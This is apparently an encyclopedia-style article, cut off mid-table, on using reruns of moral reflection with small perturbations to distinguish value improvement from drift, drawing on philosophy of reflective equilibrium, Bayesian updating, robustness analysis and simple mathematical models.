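# Robustness to perturbation as a test separating reflection from drift

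## What the test proposes and where the idea comes from

The perturbation test is a proposed way to judge whether a change in values is an improvement or mere drift when nobody can look up the right answer. When a person, a society or an AI system thinks about what matters and its values change, the test is to repeat that thinking several times with small variations and see whether the same change results.

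In an invented example, Nora reads Peter Singer in spring, the philosopher who argues that people in rich countries should give away far more than they do, and volunteers with people who agree with him. In autumn she reads Seneca, the Roman Stoic, and befriends some libertarians. By then she trusts the principle that distance does not lessen a duty to help, so she takes Seneca as advice on living cheaply, enjoys arguing with the libertarians, and ends the year giving away a fifth of her income. If she instead reads Seneca and meets the libertarians in spring, she decides that she is responsible for her own character and promises and for little else. When she reads Singer in autumn, he seems like one more person making claims on her. She admires the volunteers and gives a little, but changes nothing else.

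Both Noras have read the same books and known the same people, and each would say she learned something that year. Their values differ only because they met those books and people in a different order, which gives no reason to prefer either set of values. This is called path dependence, where a thinker's conclusion depends on the order in which they consider the material, even though they eventually consider all of it.

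### Two claims in one test

A reflection run, or run, is one complete course of thinking about values, from a stated starting point to a recorded conclusion. Nora's two years are two runs. A perturbation is a small change to a run that should not affect the right answer, such as swapping spring and autumn. An ensemble is a set of runs from the same starting point that differ only in planned perturbations and chance. Chance alone can make two runs disagree, and the amount of this disagreement is the noise floor. A perturbation has had a visible effect only if the runs differ by more than the noise floor.

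Improvement means a value change that someone makes for good reasons, by whatever standard the author under discussion accepts. The authors disagree about whether moral truths exist, so no single standard would suit them all. Drift means a value change that comes from chance, or from influences that give no reason for it. An actual value change probably contains some of each.

The test then rests on two separate claims, that a genuine improvement should recur across the ensemble and that drift should vary from run to run. If improvements always recur, one can discard a change that doesn't, because it wasn't an improvement. Keeping a change because it recurs depends on the second claim, since recurrence rules out drift only if drift always varies.

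Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. A good argument that is hard to find might turn up in only two runs out of twenty, in which case improvement does not reliably recur. An AI adviser with the same slant in every run might push all twenty the same way. This is directional drift, meaning drift in one direction caused by a shared influence, and it recurs as reliably as insight does.

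### Reflection without an answer key

The demand for this test comes largely from proposals to steer powerful AI by what people would value after reflection, instead of by what they ask for today. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), written at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to act on what humankind would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he guesses that it holds the diamond he wants. The diamond is in box B, so in the sense that matters to a helper, Fred wants box B.

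The reference page *normative extrapolated volition* gives a more everyday version, in which a friend asks for orange juice, the refrigerator holds only lemonade, and you bring the lemonade. Both cases allow a check, since Fred can open the boxes and the friend can send the lemonade back. The kind of moral reflection Yudkowsky had in mind has no such check, because only someone who has already been through the reflection could confirm the answer.

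These proposals draw on two ideas from philosophy, idealized values and reflective equilibrium. Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, defines idealized values as what a person would value if they were "perfectly wise and informed". Reflective equilibrium is the state in which a person's principles and judgments agree. Someone starts with judgments about cases (punishing an innocent man to calm a mob is wrong) and general principles (do whatever leaves people happiest overall), finds that they clash, and revises one or the other until they fit. John Rawls's 1971 account, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes a wide version. In this version, a person considers every description that their judgments might plausibly fit, together with all the relevant philosophical arguments, but this does not settle what to consider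 first.

For people who doubt that moral truths exist independently of us, the missing check on reflection is more than a practical problem, because they often say that the endpoint of reflection makes a value correct. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this view as map-making with no territory, and suspects that an inquiry whose endpoint creates its own truth is not a normal inquiry. Moral realists think the territory exists, but they are hardly better able to check the map, because they too can compare it only with more reflection.

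The post *Value evolution* takes the most pessimistic view. It argues that values have plainly changed over history, but that no observation could show, even in principle, that they have improved, because a society that agreed other values were better would already hold them. That last step is too quick, since people often want to be better than they are. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who hates a man named Steve and hopes one day to hate nobody. The complaint about evidence is harder to dismiss, because a before-and-after comparison follows only one path and cannot show whether the outcome depended on that path. Reruns would at least provide a kind of observation that history does not.

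Optimists assume that the reruns would agree. In a forum exchange under *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a commenter quotes the AI researcher Nate Soares as holding that it should not matter who shapes the future, because there should be a "path-independent attractor-well". (An attractor is a set of values that runs from many nearby starting points move towards.) Another participant had called this literally false. The essay *convergence and compromise* offers a hopeful analogy. Only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for working wings, yet flight evolved in separate animal lineages. The perturbation test looks for this kind of convergence on a narrow target. Natural selection produced this convergence in the case of flight, but it is disputed whether reflection on values has any comparable pull.

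### Where the parts come from

Yudkowsky supplied the vocabulary with three quantities, spread, muddle and distance, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace. Spread is how unpredictable, intractable or random a person's extrapolated wishes are. You might predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably not want one, or have a 30% chance of wanting one that depends on things nobody can compute. There is spread when several outcomes are likely, as in the last case. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self. At short distance, you would agree as soon as you heard the explanation. At medium distance, you would first need long education and argument, and at long distance, you would find the wish incomprehensible.

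An ensemble measures spread, or how much its runs disagree, but not distance, or how far their results are from what we can now understand. For Yudkowsky that is a serious gap, because agreement between runs can justify caution without justifying action. He imagines an 80% probability that our far-future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we couldn't now follow. Most runs would agree, but he thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, though a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists.

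He also did not expect more reflection to reduce spread automatically. Someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person, which would reduce the spread. But someone unsure what kind of person to become carries that uncertainty into every later decision, which increases the spread. He thought his AI should stop rather than guess when spread and muddle got too high. Different reasonable ways of setting up the extrapolation might lead to different self-consistent endpoints, and even a bird chirping at the programmers' window might affect which one was reached. He could accept that as long as people ended up somewhere good to live.

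Carlsmith was more concerned. In a separate essay, he examines the view that a thing is valuable for you because an idealized version of you would value it, and asks which idealized version counts. He worries that requiring full information may not settle the question, because many fully informed versions of one person may be possible and they may disagree. The order in which you learn facts, read novels and have experiences may lead you to very different values, even if you eventually go through all of them. He offers this as a possibility that resembles how people form values in ordinary life, but he doesn't demonstrate that it would persist under ideal conditions.

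The same difficulty arises when a person chooses how to reflect. Suppose Bob wants to settle his values by setting up a moral parliament, a procedure in which delegates for different moral views bargain and vote. The kind of parliament he sets up may depend on the weather, what he had for breakfast and the order in which he read things. If we ask him which of these occasions best represents his real plan for working out his values, his answer may depend on the weather too. So we can't simply let him choose which occasion counts.

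Carlsmith points out that asking the thinker whether the change was good does not help much either, because a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could sincerely describe the brainwashing as the moment they saw the light. This is the best argument for looking at many runs from outside. Carlsmith also notes that partial agreement would be informative. Even if the idealized versions of a person disagree about a lot, hardly any of them will want to spend their lives eating bricks, so a plan to do that is a mistake by the standards of nearly all of them.

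Gloor turned the worry into a more concrete procedure. He splits a reflection procedure into an environment, the options a person has, and a strategy, how the person uses them. His favourite environment is a comfortable house or campus with a superintelligent AI adviser that can run experiments in virtual reality on copies of the person. One experiment would show what the person would value if they had first met the effective altruism community (people who try to do the most good with their money and careers) in San Francisco rather than Oxford. Another would have them read Singer, or the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, after the rationality forum LessWrong instead of before it. Gloor chose these examples because they are common routes into that community, where he says people's ethical views cluster by geography and by what they read first.

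He also sketches how order could matter. If a person's attachment to a principle strengthens each time their views reach equilibrium, principles that arrive early are strengthened more times. Something like this happened to Nora in the spring.

Gloor writes that different outcomes from different runs suggest "something unreliable about the way we do reflection". But he could also explain them by saying that the person's values may be under-defined, so that even all the facts about the person don't single out one set of values as theirs. He compares this to athletic fitness, which one athlete can pursue as a marathon runner and another as a sprinter without either misunderstanding the idea. If values are like that, two runs could diverge and both be improvements, and the claim that improvement recurs would fail even though nothing went wrong in the reflection.

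Agreement between runs is also hard to interpret in Gloor's account. People with what he calls a conservative strategy guard the convictions they already have. Their runs would agree closely on those convictions, but the agreement would mostly measure how firmly they hold them. Gloor also notes that the outside world is paused in his favourite environment, with no poverty to relieve or disaster to prevent, so a person may be less likely to build a life around an urgent cause. He leaves open whether that would be good or bad. Either way, the pause would influence every run in that environment, so comparing those runs would not reveal its effect.

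A short forum note also distinguishes regular from chaotic reflection. Regular reflection resolves uncertainty about values much as ideal Bayesian inference resolves uncertainty about facts. The reasoner multiplies a starting probability by the weight of each new piece of evidence, so the order of the evidence doesn't affect the result. In chaotic reflection, an agent picks up rules, including rules about rules, finds the current set unsatisfactory and tries to generalize it into something coherent. The rule it applies first can determine where it ends up. The note adds, without proof, that even a mind that reaches regular reflection will take its first steps chaotically. If so, where an ensemble starts matters a great deal, because runs that all begin after the chaotic stage could agree closely without revealing the effects of earlier accidents.

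The perturbation test combines these parts. Yudkowsky comes closest to the full test, since his AI acts only where the extrapolation converges, but he does not treat convergence as proof that a change was for the better. Gloor draws an inference from disagreement but no matching one from agreement. The step from "it recurs" to "it is an improvement" appears only when the parts are combined, and it needs its own defence.

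### Four things to vary

Order is the plainest perturbation. Nora gets Seneca before Singer, or Singer before Seneca, and everything else stays the same.

Framing changes how advice is worded but not its content. For example, one adviser might tell someone that a donation would save a child, while another says that keeping the money would leave a child to die. Gloor expects framing to occur even with an AI built to give neutral advice, because the AI must use some wording.

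Changes to information are harder to classify. Nora might read about a flood in Bangladesh in one run and a comparable drought in Kenya in another, and it would be odd if her view of what she owes to strangers depended on which one she read about. But many facts should change people's views. Gloor mentions findings on the neuroscience of pleasure, which could rightly change the mind of someone whose theory of well-being relied on too simple a picture of motivation. Withholding those findings from half the runs would alter the question, so it would not count as a perturbation.

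Changing the company means changing the people or AI systems with whom someone reflects, or their "reflective company". Gloor gives the example of San Francisco or Oxford. He says the people one brings along are likely to influence the result, because one wants to impress them or sympathizes with what loved ones value. Years alone could distort the result in other ways, through loneliness and boredom. Solitude is therefore not a neutral baseline, and an experimenter who wants to know how company affects the result has to vary the company.

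## Philosophical arguments: which variations should not matter, and what agreement shows

If we call a change to a run a perturbation, we are claiming that it gives nobody a reason to reach a different conclusion. Probability theory comes close to proving this for changes in order. The claim is harder to defend for changes in wording, information or company, because people with different values disagree about what counts as a reason.

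### Order

Bayesian conditioning, the standard rule for revising beliefs on evidence, gives the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in. Suppose Nora thinks a charity is equally likely to be honest or crooked. A clean audit is three times as likely if the charity is honest, so it moves her odds of honesty from 1:1 to 3:1. A complaint from a former employee is half as likely if the charity is honest, so it moves them to 3:2. If she hears the complaint first, her odds go from 1:1 to 1:2 and then to the same 3:2.

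If books and friends affected Nora's values in the way that evidence affects beliefs, both versions of her year would have ended alike, and the difference between them would prove that at least one Nora had reasoned badly. But conditioning applies only when the evidence becomes certain, and experience seldom makes anything certain. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey offered a rule for uncertain evidence, with the example of looking at a piece of cloth by candlelight. A glimpse might raise your probability that the cloth is green to 0.8 without settling the matter. Under Jeffrey conditioning, you adopt the new figure for "green" and adjust your other beliefs to fit. If H is the hypothesis that the cloth belongs to your neighbour, its new probability is

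0.8 × P(H if green) + 0.2 × P(H if not green).

In general, the result of this rule depends on order. Suppose your probability for "green" starts at 0.5, one glimpse moves it to 0.8, and a second glimpse then moves it to 0.3. If you swap the two figures, you finish at 0.8 instead, because the later figure overwrites the earlier one.

Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, replied that swapping the figures does not swap the experiences behind them. An observer who falls from 0.8 to 0.3 divides the odds on green by about 9.3, while one who falls from 0.5 to 0.3 divides them by only about 2.3. A glimpse that leaves a confident observer at 0.3 must therefore have been much stronger evidence against green than one that leaves an undecided observer there. The two sequences have different inputs, so their different results are not a defect.

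Hartry Field suggested in *A Note on Jeffrey Conditionalization* (1978) that we instead describe each glimpse by how much it multiplies the odds. Starting from even odds, multiplying by 4 and dividing by 9.3 gives a probability of 0.3 in either order. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that this cannot describe sensory experience. If one look at the cloth multiplies the odds by 4, ten identical looks would multiply them by about a million, although you learn almost nothing from the later looks.

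Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, argues that Lange's reply fails as a general defence of Jeffrey's rule. On her account, the reply keeps the rule from depending on the order of its inputs only by making those inputs defective in a way that the inputs to ordinary conditioning are not.

People who reflect on their values are in much the same position as the observer by candlelight. Seneca's text is the same in autumn as in spring, but it affects Nora differently after a summer with the volunteers. Someone could use Lange's reply to argue that her two years contained different experiences, so she had no duty to end them with the same values. That may show that neither Nora reasoned badly, but the same could be said about any effect of order, and it doesn't give either Nora an argument against the other. To defend her values by pointing to the order of her year, she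 would have to name something that this order taught her and the other order could not have.

The order in which a thinker meets arguments can sometimes affect her conclusions for good reason. A student who sees a proof before learning its notation learns nothing from it, and a reply makes little sense to someone who hasn't read what it replies to. An adviser's choice of which argument to present first may also reveal which one she thinks is best. A fair test of order would therefore choose at random among sequences in which the thinker can understand each item when it arrives. Even then, an early difference may fade or grow during the run, depending on how the thinker updates.

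### Wording

Two descriptions have equivalent content if anyone who knows that one is true can work out the other without learning anything more. For example, "nine in ten patients survive the operation" is equivalent to "one in ten patients dies." If a patient accepts the operation under one description and refuses it under the other, no fact about the operation explains the change, so rewording should be the easiest perturbation to justify.

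In conversation, though, a choice of words can carry information beyond their literal meaning. Someone who calls a glass half empty suggests that it was full a moment ago. An experimenter can remove most of this extra information by telling the thinker that a coin toss determined the wording.

Moral descriptions are harder to match, as with the advisers who speak of saving a child or of leaving a child to die. For someone who judges acts only by their results, both phrases describe the same choice. Someone who thinks that failing to help is much less serious than doing harm may hear an accusation in "leaving a child to die" that the facts don't support. So whether the two wordings are equivalent is part of the moral question Nora is trying to answer.

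There is also no obvious way to present facts without framing them. Richard Brandt, a utilitarian philosopher, proposed in 1979 that a thing is good if one would desire it after "cognitive psychotherapy". Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) describes the patient as repeatedly and vividly picturing all available information that could affect his desires. Velleman objected that one fact can be pictured in many ways. A table of famine deaths, a photograph and a survivor's story may convey the same fact but produce different desires. If so, the facts alone don't determine what the patient would want, and Brandt needs a further reason to prefer one way of picturing them. Telling Nora to use all of them doesn't solve the problem, because she would still have to take them in some order and divide her attention among them.

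### Information and company

The size of a change in someone's information is a poor guide to its relevance. If Nora reads a single sentence reporting that a charity's director steals the donations, she has an excellent reason to stop giving. Translating all her books into French would change every word but give her no reason to act differently. A small perturbation therefore has to mean one that makes little difference to her reasons, and somebody has to judge which changes meet that standard.

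That judgment depends on moral views. For someone who thinks nationality is irrelevant, the flood in Bangladesh and the drought in Kenya are interchangeable. But suppose Nora's grandmother came from Dhaka, and Nora thinks people owe more to places where they have ties. For her, replacing the flood with the drought changes the question. An experimenter who treats the two as equivalent has taken a side on whether such ties matter, which may be what Nora wanted to think about.

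The experimenter could let Nora decide before the run which differences she would dismiss. This respects her starting point, but it also protects her early mistakes. If she begins by dismissing animal suffering, the experimenter would classify a film about slaughterhouses as an irrelevant influence, and any change it caused would look like drift. The experimenter could instead use only variations that nearly every moral view would dismiss, such as the weather or the typeface. This is the safest standard, but it leaves out the influences that people actually argue about. Choosing any of these standards is a value judgment, so two experimenters with different values could reasonably build different ensembles for the same person.

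The same problem is more complicated with company, because companions offer approval and affection along with their arguments. An experimenter can give every run the same arguments and vary only who presents them, but the presenter's identity can matter too. A hospice nurse who says that most of her patients feared pain more than death gives evidence that a stranger repeating her words would not. And if a thoughtful friend disagrees with Nora after considering everything she has considered, the disagreement itself may be a reason for her to be less confident.

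Some values should also depend on whom a person meets. If Nora had met different people, she would have loved different friends, and nobody would call her actual friendships drift for that reason. The test makes more sense for general values, such as how much loyalty a friend deserves, than for attachments to particular people. But the two are not always easy to separate. Devotion to a religious community, for example, is both an attachment to particular people and a view about how to live.

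### Whether more information would remove the problem

Several philosophers have based accounts of a person's good on what the person would desire with all the facts, which may seem to remove the need to sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) reconstructs how these accounts developed. They began with the view that a thing is good for you if you desire it. This fails when you want a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects, so the next version appeals to what you would desire if you knew everything about the drug. But you can hardly judge one option without knowing the alternatives, and you might not understand the facts even if you had them. Descriptions may also leave out what it is like to live a certain way. In the final version, your informed self is more intelligent than you, makes no mistakes about how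 to reach its goals, and has experienced every life open to you.

Such a self may want things that would do the actual person no good. If a labourer's informed self has learned advanced mathematics and enjoys hard proofs, that hardly shows that the labourer, who has no schooling, should spend his evenings on them. Peter Railton therefore treated the informed self as an adviser and asked what it would want the actual person to want in that person's situation.

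These accounts are attractive partly because, as Loeb (1995) observes, they connect a person's good with what could motivate that person. They also seem to eliminate path dependence, since every route leads to the same complete set of facts.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable, and his argument bears directly on order. Suppose an adviser has to compare your possible lives by experiencing them one after another. Earlier lives will change how she experiences later ones. If she has already lived in Paris and Tokyo, she can't experience life in a remote village as a contented villager who has never seen anywhere else does, because part of what that life is like is not knowing the alternatives. If she starts with the village, some other life comes late, and she experiences that one differently. There may be no order in which she experiences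 every life as the person living it would.

She could instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all her memories at the end. She would then have to combine verdicts reached from very different points of view, and nothing in the lives themselves determines how much weight each verdict should get. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel concluded that the limits these accounts remove are part of what lets us value things as we do.

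Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that there is a viewpoint outside all these lives from which to judge them. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, contrasts choosing a life with choosing ice cream. You can try licorice and then peach without becoming a different person, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality left on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that this is a vexing problem, but not that such an adviser is impossible.

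Rosati also questions why anyone should follow the adviser. The adviser needs empathy to understand how your bluntness hurts your friends. If you lack empathy, her advice may not move you. Similarly, if you hate chocolate, you have no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of you who loves chocolate wants it.

Defenders have several answers, many of which Gwern surveys in *Against utilitarianism*. Gwern argues that Sobel's case requires the adviser never to make a mistake, which no moral system could achieve. For example, someone could build a bomb that explodes only if a certain computer program ever stops running, and for some programs no general method can determine whether they stop. If the adviser may sometimes be wrong, she can have incomplete information and occasionally contradict herself, as ordinary people do when they give good advice.

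Others weaken the demand for information. Norlin suggests that "full information" could mean everything the person is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept this. Brandt's version limited the information to the science of the person's day, and Loeb objected that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on when they live. Anton Tupa, in a 2006 dissertation that Gwern summarizes, denies that the adviser has to live the lives, because knowing facts about a life may be enough to judge it well. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati's worry about authority by treating people's ideals as part of what motivates them. On this view, someone who lacks empathy but wants it has some reason to listen to an empathetic adviser.

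The best reply is that a full-information account of well-being need not rank every pair of lives. A commenter on Gwern's essay compares this to baldness, since a good definition of "bald" doesn't divide all heads sharply into bald and not bald. If your informed selves are split between two lives, the two may be incomparable for you, but if nearly all of them recommend the same life, their agreement settles which is better for you.

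This reply gives the perturbation test a clear role, which is to find where runs agree. An ensemble resembles the version of Sobel's adviser who forgets each life before starting the next, because no run has access to what happened in the others. But an experimenter who looks only for agreement doesn't have to merge conflicting verdicts into one, which is the step that caused the problem. She still has to accept Sobel's main point. There may be no neutral order to find, and more information may never settle the questions on which the runs disagree.

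Even runs with identical information can end differently without any mistake. Shemmer imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but doesn't require. Other informed versions of the same person could reasonably remain unconverted. The conversion may be an improvement by the convert's standards, but it would often fail to recur in other runs. Shemmer responds by allowing an informed self to recommend something only if someone the actual person has good reason to trust could in principle see the justification. The unconverted person would then be under no pressure to follow the convert.

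### What agreement can prove

Scientists have a similar problem when they work with models they know are false in detail. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the ecologist Richard Levins recommended analysing a problem with several models that make different simplifying assumptions. If the models all lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". William Wimsatt developed this into a general account of robustness analysis in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). He argued that agreement between independent ways of detecting something is a good sign that it is real, as when you can both see and feel the edge of a table.

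Agreement is much less informative when the results are not independent. Wimsatt discussed mathematical models of group selection, the idea that natural selection can favour traits because they help whole groups to survive. Many such models had given the same result, that the effect was weak. The biologist Michael Wade then found that they shared assumptions unfavourable to group selection, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it had seemed. Similarly, directional drift would push reflection runs towards the same conclusion, and a reader could mistake their agreement for evidence of reflection.

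Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober made a more general objection in 1993. If at least one model in a set is true, anything the models all imply is true. But if all the models are false, their agreement doesn't make their conclusion true, and it may only reflect something they have in common. Usually, nobody knows whether the set contains a true model. Levins replied that his models share a core of well-supported assumptions and differ in their simplifications. Agreement then shows that the result comes from the core, and the evidence for the core is evidence for the result.

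Levins's reply applies fairly well to reflection. The runs in an ensemble share Nora's starting values and the arguments she considers, but differ in accidents such as the season when she reads Singer. If the runs agree, their conclusion probably doesn't come from those accidents. Whether the conclusion is good still depends on what the runs share. If they share an adviser who leans towards giving, their agreement may reflect the adviser's influence more than Nora's reasons.

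Jonah Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), offers a better guide to choosing variations than general independence. On his account, a new way of getting a result adds support if it rules out a rival explanation that the earlier ways could not. Brownian motion is an example. When the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen grains jittering in water in 1827, one possible explanation was that they were alive. Seeing particles of powdered rock jitter too ruled this out, which looking at more fresh pollen could not have done.

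For reflection, a hundred more runs with the same adviser are like a hundred more grains of fresh pollen. They can rule out chance as an explanation, but not the adviser's slant. A few runs with a different adviser, or without one, would test for that slant better.

### The argument in numbers

Bayes's rule shows how much evidence agreement provides. Suppose that Nora's values have changed and that there are three possible explanations: improvement, random drift and directional drift, here called shared bias. Before any reruns, an observer gives improvement a probability of 0.4, random drift 0.4 and shared bias 0.2 (all figures here are invented). She then sees a nearly unanimous ensemble, which she thinks had a probability of 0.8 if the change was an improvement or shared bias, and 0.05 if it was random drift.

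For each explanation, she multiplies the starting probability by the chance of near-unanimity. The three products add up to 0.50, so she divides each by 0.50 to get her new probabilities.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of near-unanimity | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Random drift | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Shared bias | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

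The agreement has almost ruled out random drift as an explanation. But improvement is still twice as likely as shared bias, as it was before the reruns, because agreement was equally likely under both. More runs of the same kind can't change that ratio, so even if they ruled out random drift completely, the probability of improvement would rise only to two thirds.

A variation that meets Schupbach's condition would do better. Suppose the observer replaces the adviser with one who shares no known slant with the first, and the runs agree again. If she thinks this agreement had a probability of 0.8 under improvement and 0.2 under shared bias, the odds in favor of improvement rise from 2:1 to 8:1, a probability of nearly 0.89.

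Disagreement is also informative, but it doesn't rule out improvement. If the original ensemble had failed to reach near-unanimity, the same figures would give probabilities of 0.76 for random drift, 0.16 for improvement and 0.08 for shared bias. An observer who discarded the change would lose an improvement about one time in six.

The 0.8 for improvement is the most doubtful figure, because it assumes that good reasons nearly always prevail. If the argument behind Nora's change is hard to find, a real improvement might produce near-unanimity only 30% of the time. A nearly unanimous ensemble would then leave the probability of improvement at 0.40, where it started, and raise the probability of shared bias from 0.20 to 0.53. So when a good argument is hard to find, near-unanimity is a reason to ask whether a shared bias produced it.

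### Realists and anti-realists

So far, the observer's standard has defined "improvement". Moral realists can instead treat runs as instruments for measuring moral truths. The philosopher David Enoch, in a 2005 passage quoted under *Against utilitarianism*, compares this with a watch. Checking a watch's batteries makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. Similarly, agreement among many watches is evidence of the time, provided nobody set them all from the same wrong clock.

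To use this comparison, a realist has to explain why reflection would track moral truth. If it doesn't, near-unanimity is no more likely when the conclusion is true than when it is false, and the 0.8 in the table loses its justification. Sharon Street raised a version of this problem in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Natural selection favoured creatures who cared about their children and their own survival, whether or not those things are objectively valuable. This influence is present in every human run, so changing the books or companions would not remove it.

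Anti-realists deny that there is an independent truth to measure. Enoch uses his watch comparison to challenge those who hold that the endpoint of reflection makes a value correct. If the correct time were whatever a watch showed, there would be no reason to check its batteries. It is similarly unclear why anti-realists should care about improving or repeating reflection. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends them with ordinary cases. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. With better information, her desire would respond to what the marriage would really be like, and one can think this important without believing in independent moral truths.

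Anti-realists can give agreement a similar role. It suggests that Nora's new values respond to the things she now values and to her deeper commitments, and have little to do with the season in which she read Singer. It also suggests that there is an answer to what she would value on reflection. Shared bias remains a problem, because if every run had included the same brainwashing, the runs would agree and we would still want to reject the result. An anti-realist can't say that those runs missed the truth, so she has to say that they weren't suitable reflection, which again raises the question of which influences to allow.

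The two camps can nevertheless make the same predictions. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* separates the question of whether moral truths exist from the empirical question of what people would accept after hearing many arguments. A realist and a Kantian anti-realist could both expect everyone to converge, and disagree only about whether to call the endpoint the truth. Another realist could agree with a Humean anti-realist that people will never converge, but still hold that one set of values is true. The essay also asks whether only one series of arguments would satisfy everyone, or whether people could happily accept several series that lead to different conclusions. Varying the order and selection of arguments would provide evidence on that question before anyone settles whether moral truths exist.

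The difference matters more when the runs disagree, as Nora's two years do. A realist will usually say that at least one Nora is mistaken, and so has a reason to keep looking for the mistake. An anti-realist may say that both have reflected well and that Nora's values didn't settle the matter in advance. On that view, she can choose either life without being mistaken.

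## Mathematical and computer models of reflection

Nora began both years with the same values, but the values she ended them with were far apart. A small early difference can grow like this or fade, depending on how each step of thinking changes the values left by the step before. Simple equations can show the main possibilities.

The number x represents how much Nora thinks she owes to strangers. Zero is a middling view, and higher numbers mean she thinks she owes more. A step might be reading a book or having a long conversation. Real values have many dimensions, and the numbers below are invented, but one dimension is enough to show how runs of the model come together or separate.

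### Five ways for a value to change

In a contracting process, each step moves x part of the way towards a fixed value, m:

new x = m + 0.9 × (old x − m).

Each step reduces any difference between two runs by 10%. If the runs start 1 apart, they are 0.35 apart after ten steps and 0.12 after twenty. Reflection would behave like this if good reasons kept leading Nora towards the same view wherever she started.

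In a random walk, nothing pulls her back. Each step adds a chance amount, e, which is as likely to be negative as positive:

new x = old x + e.

Under drift, a starting difference never shrinks, but accumulating noise gradually makes it hard to detect. If e has a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance of x across runs grows by 0.01 at every step, so the standard deviation across runs is 0.45 after twenty steps and 1 after a hundred. If we add the same noise to the contracting process, the standard deviation levels off at about 0.23, because each step also shrinks the noise from earlier steps.

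In a sensitive process, differences multiply:

new difference = 1.2 × old difference.

This could happen if Nora chose each book to suit her latest view, so a slight leaning led to more and more one-sided reading. Two runs that start 0.01 apart are 0.06 apart after ten steps and 0.38 apart after twenty. The gap must stop growing when the runs reach the most extreme views she could hold.

A process can also have two attractors, as in

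new x = old x + 0.2 × (old x − old x³).

Here x settles at 1 if it starts above zero and at −1 if it starts below, so a small change in the starting point changes where x settles only if x starts near zero. Runs that start at 0.50 and 0.52 both end almost exactly at 1. Runs that start at 0.01 and −0.01 are also 0.02 apart, but they end at opposite attractors.

In directional drift, every step includes the same push:

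new x = old x + 0.05 + e.

Without noise, every run rises by 1 in twenty steps. With the same noise as before, about 99% of runs still rise. The average rise grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. After a hundred steps the average rise is 5 and the standard deviation is 1, so directional drift looks more consistent the longer it continues.

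### What reruns would reveal

Reruns can distinguish a contracting process from a random walk or a sensitive process only if they are long enough. After five steps, the standard deviation is 0.19 in the noisy contracting process and 0.22 in the random walk, which is too close to tell apart with twenty runs. After a hundred steps, the standard deviations are 0.23 and 1. In the sensitive process, an experimenter who can detect only differences above 0.1 would see no effect from a 0.01 perturbation after ten steps, but a large effect after twenty.

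The result also depends on where the runs start. With two attractors, an ensemble that starts at 0.5 ends at 1 every time, and the experimenter might conclude that reflection has only one destination. An ensemble that starts near zero would reveal the other one, but she would have to run it for more than ten steps, because runs that start at 0.01 and −0.01 have only reached 0.06 and −0.06 by then.

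Even a process that reliably converges can fail a test that changes the order of arguments if the run stops soon after the last one. Suppose that reading Singer adds 1 to x, reading Seneca subtracts 1, and Nora, who starts at zero, reads one at the first of twenty steps and the other at the last. If the effects simply add, she ends at zero in either order. Bayesian conditioning works this way if we write odds as logarithms, which is why the audit and the complaint about the charity gave the same result in both orders. But in a contracting process with m at zero, the first book's effect shrinks to 0.14 by the end, while the last book still has its full effect. Nora ends at −0.86 if she reads Seneca last and at 0.86 if she reads Singer last. Twenty further steps without either book would reduce these figures to about −0.11 and 0.11.

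No number of reruns can distinguish contraction towards good values from every kind of directional drift. Reruns can reveal a constant push, because runs that start apart stay apart. But an adviser who wants Nora to give more will probably stop pushing once she agrees with him. In that case, his influence follows the contracting equation, with m at the view he prefers. If Nora's best reasons would have led her to the same number, the two processes produce identical runs. This is why near-unanimity left the odds between improvement and shared bias unchanged in the Bayesian example.

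### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

These equations leave out most of what people do when they reflect, such as noticing that two of their judgments clash and deciding which to give up. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a computer model of that process. A simulated thinker has commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles meant to imply those commitments. The logical connections between the sentences are fixed, and the thinker knows all of them.

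Their worked examples use seven abstract sentences. The table below keeps the logical connections from those examples but adds invented content about Nora.

| Sentence | If Duty is true | If Promise is true | Nora's starting view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty: Nora must help strangers anywhere with her time and money | – | False | None |
| Promise: Nora owes people only what she has promised them | False | – | None |
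| Suffering is equally bad wherever it happens | True | Open | Accepts |
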